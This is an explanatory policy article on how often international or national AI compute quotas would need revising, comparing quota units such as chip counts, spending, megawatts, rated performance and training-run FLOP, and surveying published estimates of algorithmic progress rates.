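# How often to revise compute quotas as chips and training methods improve

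## What a compute quota fixes and why its effect changes

A compute quota limits the AI computing power that a state or firm may own, acquire or use. "Compute" covers both the specialized chips behind AI systems and the arithmetic those chips carry out. Researchers in AI governance have proposed quotas to slow the development of the most capable ("frontier") systems, and a quota could also keep rival states in balance. The number set by a quota stays fixed until the parties revise it, while the technology keeps improving. Ten thousand of the best chips on sale in 2028 will do more work than ten thousand of the best from 2026, and developers will get more out of each unit of work, so the parties have to decide how often to revise the quota.

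No international compute quota is in force. The United States came close to one in January 2025, when the Biden administration capped compute exports to most countries (CNAS, 2025), but the US government has since withdrawn the rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House's agreement with six AI firms as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, tools they believe the world lacks. Dario Amodei, a signatory and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, then argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and for writing speed limits into law in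 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Why compute is the input governments could count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to render images, and from similar chips built for AI. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Limiting FLOP is different from limiting FLOP/s, just as limiting how far a car travels is different from limiting its speed.

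Developers use compute in two ways, to train models and to run them. In training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, takes far less compute each time, but the total across many questions can be large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Much the same hardware is used for both, so a cap on a developer's chips limits how large a model it can train and how many copies of that model it can run.

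Compute suits a quota because the other inputs to AI development are hard to limit. Anyone who obtains an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of research talent. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time. Large collections of chips are also conspicuous. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

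The supply chain is narrow as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. The paper also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. That is a good count for outsiders working from public information, but it leaves somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner, which a treaty would have to find through declarations and inspections.

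### Limits on stock, on flow and on use

A stock limit caps how many chips a party can own at one time. It encourages the party to replace old chips with better ones, because an owner limited to 10,000 chips will want each one to be the best available.

A flow limit caps the number of chips that manufacturers make, or that a party buys, in a year. Sastry and colleagues use "compute quota" to mean a legal ceiling on yearly production, and they call the idea crude. It would raise prices for everyone who needs chips, discourage investment in new factories, and probably cut the profits of powerful manufacturers, who would then oppose it. A flow limit also slows the growth of the total stock of chips but does not stop it. If the world has 20 million chips, factories add the permitted 5 million a year, and no chips are retired, the total grows by 25% in the first year, 20% in the second and 14%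 in the fourth. Only two of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on production.

Use limits restrict what owners do with their compute without restricting ownership. Some cap the size of a single training run, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Others cap the share of compute used for a particular purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let AI companies spend at most 15% of their compute on research that makes models more capable, starting in January 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would limit that research by setting minimums for other uses, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work that the company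 must publish, which leaves 5% for everything else.

A quota set as a share of a company's compute doesn't limit the absolute amount. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% cuts the research compute by a factor of about 4.3. Once the company's total compute has grown 4.3-fold, its researchers have as much as they had before the cap, and the company still complies.

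### Effective compute

What a quota permits depends on five quantities multiplied together:

**effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × time × utilization × software efficiency**

Performance is the chip's peak rate in FLOP/s. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice, which is below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Multiplying the first four factors gives the actual size of the training run in FLOP. Software efficiency is a pure number that starts at 1 on some base date and rises as better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute. With a gain of 3, one run achieves what would have taken three times the compute under the old methods.

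Suppose a quota allows a firm 10,000 chips. The firm buys H100s, whose peak rate is about 990 trillion operations per second, and trains a model for 100 days at 30% utilization. The run comes to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 2 × 10^25 that Sastry and colleagues cite for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Two years later the firm still owns exactly 10,000 chips. But they are newer chips with 2.5 times the performance, the firm trains for 150 days, its engineers have pushed utilization to 40%, and software efficiency has tripled each year:

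2.5 × 1.5 × 1.33 × 9 = 45

An inspector who counts the chips finds no violation, but the quota now permits 45 times as much effective compute as when the parties last set it. That factor is the quota's drift, or how much effective compute has grown while the quota stayed the same. Better chips, longer runs and higher utilization increased actual FLOP fivefold, and better software contributed the other factor of nine. These inputs are invented, but the software figure is on the cautious side because Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

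The factors differ in how much room they have. Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a firm that starts at 30% can gain 3.3-fold from it at the very most, and a run of a full year is only 3.65 times as long as a run of 100 days. Chip performance and software efficiency have no comparable ceiling in sight, and over several years they will make up most of the drift. Each kind of limit leaves a different set of factors free:

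| Limit | What it fixes | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | Number of chips | Performance, time, utilization, software efficiency |
| Flow of new chips | Chips added per year | Number of chips and all the other factors |
| Size of a training run, in FLOP | Chips × performance × time × utilization, for one run | Software efficiency, number of runs |
| Share of compute for research | Research compute relative to the total | Total compute, software efficiency |

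A cap on chip numbers is still useful. According to data in Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to early 2023, or fourfold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. The remaining growth, about threefold a year, came mainly from developers spending more on larger clusters. A cap on the number of chips would have prevented most of this remaining growth, which was the larger part of the growth in hardware.

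Simple multiplication may also overstate the drift somewhat, because it assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If savings keep growing with scale, a quota that limits the size of training runs also limits part of the software gain. The experiment used very little compute by frontier standards, so it is a reason to be cautious about the formula but not yet enough to correct it.

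### Three aims for a quota

How much a drift of 45 matters depends on what the parties want. They may want to stop anyone from building AI beyond a certain level of capability. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP has this aim, and it uses the size of the training run as a proxy for the model's capability.

Or they may care mostly about how they compare with each other, and want a stable ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one. American negotiators would presumably want a quota that roughly preserved that ratio, and Chinese negotiators would want a different one, but both could agree that whatever ratio they settled on should last.

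The remaining aim is a chosen pace of growth. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds. It distinguishes among limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. A compute quota limits an input, so parties who use one to set a pace influence progress indirectly and have to keep estimating how much progress a given amount of compute will produce.

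The same technical change can defeat one of these aims without affecting another. Suppose state A has a quota of 900,000 chips and state B has 100,000, and they have agreed that neither should exceed what A's 900,000 chips could do on the day of signing. Within a year, the performance of the best chips doubles, software efficiency triples, and both states benefit from both improvements. Each now has six times its original effective compute. The ratio between them is still the agreed nine to one, but A can now reach six times the ceiling.

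Suppose instead that chips stay the same, but B alone discovers training methods three times as efficient and keeps them secret. B's 100,000 chips now do the work of 300,000, so the ratio drops from 9:1 to 3:1 without anyone buying a chip. Neither exceeds the ceiling, because A has gained nothing and B is still far below it.

Sastry and colleagues make the related point that the compute needed to reach any particular level of capability falls every year, while the compute needed to stay at the frontier rises for as long as larger runs keep yielding gains. A government worried about one specific danger, such as AI that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, therefore has to revise its quota often. A government worried only about its rival could leave its quota unchanged for longer if both sides improve at the same rate, but rivals tend to doubt that they do.

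A quota meant to hold growth to an agreed pace can require companies to switch off chips, even though the agreement allows growth. Suppose A and B had agreed to let effective compute double each year, but technology alone produces the sixfold rise. To get back to a doubling, they would have to cut A's quota from 900,000 chips to 300,000, so A's companies would have to switch off two-thirds of their chips.

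### Certainty against accuracy

No company would willingly finance a data center on those terms. Builders want to know several years ahead how many chips they may run, and chipmakers want to know how many they may sell. New chip factories take years and many billions of dollars to build, and Sastry and colleagues point out that if existing ones already run at capacity, lifting a quota may bring no additional chips for several years. The need for notice is also growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that projects take longer to go from start to deployment as they use more compute. States also want a stable quota, because each will have traded something for its share, and reopening the figure gives the other side a chance to bargain for more.

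But a number left unchanged for several years no longer reflects what the parties agreed. Sastry and colleagues discuss an alternative with frequent reviews, called a "compute reserve". A public body would buy most of the newest AI chips and release them to the market at a rate it considered safe, reviewing the evidence about every six months. After one review, it might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest until at least the next review. They offer six months as an illustration and don't calculate it. Reviews this frequent would give the limit little time to become outdated, but a company planning a project that takes three years to build would learn its chip supply only six months at a time.

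Drift also compounds, so doubling the interval between reviews squares the factor by which the permitted effective compute grows. At the sixfold annual rate of the two-state example, a quota left unchanged for six months permits about 2.4 times the original effective compute by its last day. The multiple is 36 after two years and 1,296 after four.

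## Choosing the unit in which the quota is counted

How much a quota loosens as chips improve depends on the unit in which it is counted. A limit on operations per second permits the same amount of computing whichever chips the owner buys, whereas a limit on the number of chips permits more as chips get faster. Better training methods let developers do more with the same quota in any unit, so the choice of unit depends mainly on hardware and on what an inspector can check.

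### Chips, money and megawatts

Chips are easy to count because manufacturers know how many they have shipped, each device has its own serial number, and an inspector can compare the records with the chips in the racks. But performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a quota counted in chips permits twice the computing power after about 18 months. Such a quota would also reward designers for making chips bigger. Nvidia's GB300 already joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and a buyer with plenty of money and few permitted chips would pay a high price for a package that joined four.

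Owners get the increase only as they replace old chips. Epoch AI found that a typical leading chip was released 3.9 years before the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Under a stock limit, owners would probably replace chips sooner.

Auditors could use invoices and company accounts to enforce a limit on spending. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* combines sales and price estimates for 24 chips and finds that a dollar bought about 49% more rated performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A reviewer in mid-2024 would have seen little reason to change a spending quota, but by the end of 2025 the same budget would have bought more than twice as much performance.

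Prices also differ between buyers. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip bought about 2.5 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, because Google pays only its manufacturing partners. A spending quota would therefore favor firms that design their own chips, and any firm could get more compute within its quota by buying chips cheaply from an affiliate. If the quota reduced demand and chip prices fell, the same budget would also buy more compute.

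When the limit covers the whole cost of developing a model, developers can also change what they spend the money on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. The paper recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer who keeps one low is still subject to the threshold for the other.

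Power use is harder to hide than spending. An inspector can read the meter at a data center's grid connection, and substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. If a state refuses to let anyone into its data halls, megawatts may be the only unit its rivals can check. But a meter reading doesn't show how much of the power goes to AI chips rather than ordinary servers, and more efficient chips do more work for the same power.

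Estimates of that efficiency gain differ somewhat. Epoch AI gives a 40% yearly gain for leading chips and, in the same sentence, a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29%. Its comparison of Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024) shows a threefold gain in four years, or about 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 34% for whole AI supercomputers. A rate near 34% fits most of these estimates, and at that rate megawatts drift the slowest of the three physical and financial units.

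### Rated performance

The parties could instead count the speed that manufacturers state for their chips. US export rules do this with total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the entry for advanced chips since the October 2023 rule that the Federal Register published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The definition is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

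MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations and explains the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers also advertise faster rates for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, and these rates do not count. Specification sheets already treat a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice one multiplies the peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length:

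- H100 at 16 bits: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- GB300 at 8 bits: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- GB300 at 4 bits: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800 and the GB300 a TPP of about 60,000. The GB300 accounted for just over half of the AI chip spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are faster still.

Many analysts prefer H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture, but the parties would have to say which rating defines them. One GB300 equals 3.8 H100s by TPP but only 2.5 by speed at 8 bits, so a party could gain or lose a third of its quota depending on the rating chosen.

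The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has already set a yearly limit in this unit. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in its text of February 2025, lets exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without a separate license. That amounts to about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300s, so the permitted number of chips falls as chips improve, without a change to the rule. License applicants must also state the total TPP of the chips they want to export, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. To check a quota counted in TPP, an inspectorate would need little more than a count of chips by model and a table of their TPP ratings.

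The table sets out how quickly better hardware alone raises what each unit permits:

| Quota unit | Hardware drift per year | Time to double | Hardware progress that goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5 years | All gains in performance per chip |
| Money, after inflation | 1.49× (1.36–1.66) | 1.7 years | Gains in performance per dollar |
| Megawatts | about 1.34× (1.29–1.40) | 2.4 years | Gains in performance per watt |
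| TPP or H100-equivalents | 1× in rated speed | Does not double | Memory, links between chips, utilization |
| FLOP per training run | 1× | Does not double | Faster and cheaper runs, so more of them |

### Number formats

Some of the growth in rated speed comes from doing the arithmetic less precisely. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format 16. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store, and halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed. At a constant 16 bits, performance has risen by only 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. That figure and the 1.6-fold figure may cover slightly different chips and years, but shorter formats and the circuits built for them account for much of the difference.

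TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, which is meant to cancel the speed gained by using fewer bits. This works for the H100, which runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and has the same TPP either way. The GB300 is different because Nvidia gave it extra speed only at 4 bits. Its predecessor, the GB200, performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 40,000 at either bit length. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed but is 50% faster at 4 bits, which raises its TPP by 50% without helping a developer who trains at 8 bits.

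Training at 4 bits is difficult. A model learns through a great many small corrections, and rounding to only 16 possible values erases many of them, so developers keep the sensitive steps at higher precision. Rounding does less harm when running a finished model. Epoch AI notes that new formats have taken three to four years to become widely used in past cycles, so a chip's rating can rise years before most training benefits. Conversely, a developer who moves training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same H100s can nearly double the operations performed per second, while the chips' TPP does not change. Neither effect should last indefinitely, because there is little or no room to go below 4 bits.

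### Memory, links and utilization

When a chip runs below 100% utilization, it is often waiting for memory. To generate each token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's answer, the chip has to read the model's active weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. When the chip serves few users at once, it performs one or two operations for every byte it reads, although its design allows for 200 to 300, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC. Between the A100 and Rubin, low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 11-fold. Rated performance may therefore overstate progress for this kind of work.

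Measurements of entire systems show the opposite, probably largely because of the links between chips. Developers spread a large model over many chips, which constantly exchange results. A standard H100 server joins eight chips with Nvidia's fastest links, and a GB300 rack joins 72. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that the GB300 system ran models up to 65 times as fast as H100s with both at 8 bits, compared with the 2.5 times expected from their ratings. Most work will gain far less than this best case.

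A global estimate is more useful for a quota. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, with its total 8-bit computing capacity. The first grew 4.6-fold and the second 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated performance did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That rate may not last, because it covers a single year in which buyers were switching to a new generation of chips. If it did last, the agent work allowed by a quota in rated performance would grow faster than the rated speed allowed by a quota in chips. A quota in megawatts has the same weakness. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests, racks of the new Vera Rubin system did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks.

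Owners can also get more computation from the chips they already have. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes splitting work so that one group of chips handles the part that needs the most arithmetic and another handles the part that needs the most memory. This raises utilization considerably without changing the chips' rated performance.

One response is to include memory and link speed in the unit. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for comparing chips on both as well as on FLOP/s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts the world's chips in H100-equivalents but switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many research agents they could run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would keep memory speed and link speed for secondary checks, because both are too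 complex and variable to serve as a clear limit. The history of US chip rules supports some caution. The first rule, in October 2022, had a threshold for link speed, Nvidia sold versions of its chips with slower links to China, and the 2023 rule dropped the threshold. TPP remains a reasonable measure for training, where developers can keep the arithmetic units much busier.

### A quota of 100,000 chips, refilled

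Suppose that in 2023 a firm filled a quota of 100,000 chips with H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data center at 15 times that size. The chips cost $3 billion at Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000 each. They draw 70 megawatts at 700 watts each, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Their combined TPP is 1.58 billion. The parties could have set the quota in chips, dollars, megawatts or TPP, and each version would have permitted the same hardware on the day of signing.

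The firm then replaces all its H100s with GB300s, which draw about 1,400 watts and cost about $42,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's figures imply:

| Quota as written in 2023 | GB300s permitted | Rated performance (TPP) against 2023 | Speed at 8 bits against 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 3.8× | 2.5× |
| $3 billion | 71,000 | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| 70 megawatts | 50,000 | 1.9× | 1.3× |
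| 1.58 billion TPP | 26,400 | 1.0× | 0.67× |

Under the chip quota, the firm ends up with nearly four times the rated performance it had in 2023, and under the power quota, nearly twice. Under the TPP quota, it has to give up almost three-quarters of its chips, and if it trains at 8 bits, its speed falls by a third. It would do better to keep its H100s for training or learn to train at 4 bits. A TPP quota can therefore become stricter than the parties intended when ratings rise because of a number format that developers do not yet use for training.

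### Operations in a training run

A limit on FLOP per training run applies to the arithmetic that chips perform. A developer can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed, the running time and the utilization, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and an auditor can compare the two results. Faster hardware does not raise the limit. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a limit set at the size of today's largest run would soon hold developers back.

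A ceiling on each run would not limit how many runs a developer makes. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as a typical proposed ceiling for a run and 10^20 FLOP/s as a typical figure for the capacity of a cluster. A cluster of that capacity, which is about 100,000 H100s working at 16 bits, would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in four days at 30% utilization. It could complete more than 90 such runs in a year, all within the ceiling.

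Much of the work also falls outside any single run. After initial training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. If the rules treat each stage as a separate run, a developer can keep every stage under the limit and still use several times the limit on one model. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, a technique called distillation. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made its V3 model partly by distilling the more powerful R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1.

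Their remedy is to count all the compute the developer uses to produce the finished system, including compute for teacher models, data generation and abandoned attempts. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and models and data already freely available. The second exemption needs a safeguard, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, resume work on it and count from zero. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. They would also have regulators revisit thresholds and counting rules every three or six months.

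Even a full count of this kind would miss research that belongs to no particular model. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

The limit also leaves out compute spent when people use the model. With the same training compute, a model can solve problems it would fail if it answered at once, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. A model with 100 billion active weights that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning per answer therefore uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP per answer. A billion such answers use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the proposed ceiling for training.

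### Matching the unit to the aim

Parties who want a ceiling on capability should count the total FLOP used for everything that went into a model, because no other unit here measures the inputs to a single system. They also need a limit on the stock of chips, measured in TPP, because otherwise developers could run as many experiments as they liked and give a permitted model as much inference compute as they could afford.

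Parties that want a stable ratio between them can tolerate drift that affects both sides equally, so they can choose the unit that is easiest to check. If they admit each other's inspectors, the easiest unit is total processing performance (TPP), which can be calculated by counting the chips of each model. If they don't, the easiest unit is megawatts, although a power quota favors the side with more efficient chips.

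A quota meant to set a pace should count rated performance (TPP). The total then grows only when the parties decide to raise the quota, and no one has to switch off chips because a new generation was faster than expected. The parties would also need a limit based on measured performance for running AI agents, because a unit of rated performance did 1.8 times as much of that work after a single year.

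## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Better software lets developers train more capable models under the same ceiling on training FLOP, whereas faster chips do not affect such a ceiling. To decide when to lower it, the parties need a yearly rate of software progress, or how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

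### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

One method needs three facts about each model: when it came out, how much compute its developer used to train it, and how it scored on a benchmark (a standard test) or an index of several. The steps are simple:

1. Choose a score.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release.
3. Keep only those that needed less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
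4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against time, and fit a straight line.

The rate of progress is how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP and the most efficient one a year later took 10^24, the requirement is falling tenfold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It takes training compute from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, and fits a separate line at each of a dozen score levels. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

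Each line is based on two to eight models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. One line falls nearly 30,000-fold a year. It begins with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls more than 3,000-fold a year, so other models distort it too. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute, which works out to a fall of more than 200 million-fold a year.

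### Fitting an equation to all the models

The alternative is to write down how performance depends on compute and date, and fit that equation to every model at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from an established formula:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

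**effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)**

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so software progress multiplies effective compute by e^(a + b) each year. The equation was fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

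The estimate depends heavily on the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten best together gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time, which means the compute needed falls between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a rate of 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study that appears to be this one. A negotiator who relies on that rate will be using data that end in 2023.

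A 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses newer models and a simpler equation. It expresses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, as k × log(compute) + b. It estimates k from families of models that one developer built in several sizes with the same methods. The term b represents software quality and covers whatever compute doesn't explain. According to Epoch AI's review of the literature, the paper's main result was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the model family. Fitting the data differently gave 20-fold. The review also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold, with a range of 2 to 40.

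Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more data, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first part of the sample and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those two periods. But according to their coefficients, all of that gain came before the middle of 2024. The result also depends on which models are included. Their formula gives only 1.7-fold over the whole period for the 61 smaller models from major developers, and about 50-fold for the 61 larger ones.

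### Retraining old designs

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all those tested reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying their separate savings.

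They also ran the experiment in which the transformer's compute savings over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. They extended that trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and got a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. (An earlier version of the paper gave 2.23-fold a year, the figure in Epoch AI's review.) The switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data together account for about 1,300-fold of the total. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, or 9% a year.

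The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extending a trend by five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in data and everything developers have learned since 2023.

| Source | Evidence | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on methods from 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Sensitive to extrapolation |
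| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models scored on the ECI | 6× | 2–50× (by model family) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | 1.4–11× (by sample) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60×; 20× expected | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from the literature, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Anson Ho wrote the Epoch AI review and was first author on the 2024 paper, so the estimate rose from about threefold to tenfold partly because one researcher changed his mind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer estimate of the overall rate as of September 2026.

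### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for something that a model can already do. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods improve the best model that developers can build with a given budget. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models already exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with today's budgets, and nobody has trained an obsolete design on a billion-dollar budget.

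Catch-up is probably faster as well. A follower knows that the goal can be reached, can read what others have published, and can train on the output of more advanced models. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. At the frontier, by contrast, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start.

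*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect slower progress at a fixed budget. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable with each amount of initial training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. The stable limits are hard to reconcile with tenfold progress every year, unless those four benchmarks had little room left for improvement.

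Parties that want to cap capability should use the catch-up rate once a model has reached the level they fear, because they need to know how soon a smaller training run could match it. Parties that want to control how fast the best systems improve need the frontier rate.

### Data, distillation and later training

Epoch AI's review points out a difficulty with its own best guess, which is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate implies that DeepSeek-V3's developers used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2's did, even though the two designs are not very different.

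Better data may explain part of the gap. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han tested this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing older and newer model designs and text collections. Better data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

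*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, tuning the code to the hardware 2.5-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and better data 8-fold. In the formula for effective compute, the first two belong mostly under hardware and utilization, which leaves 40-fold for software, or 1.7-fold a year. The post suggests that company figures, such as Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, probably count some hardware and utilization gains as software. If so, a quota designer who used such a figure in the formula would count those gains twice.

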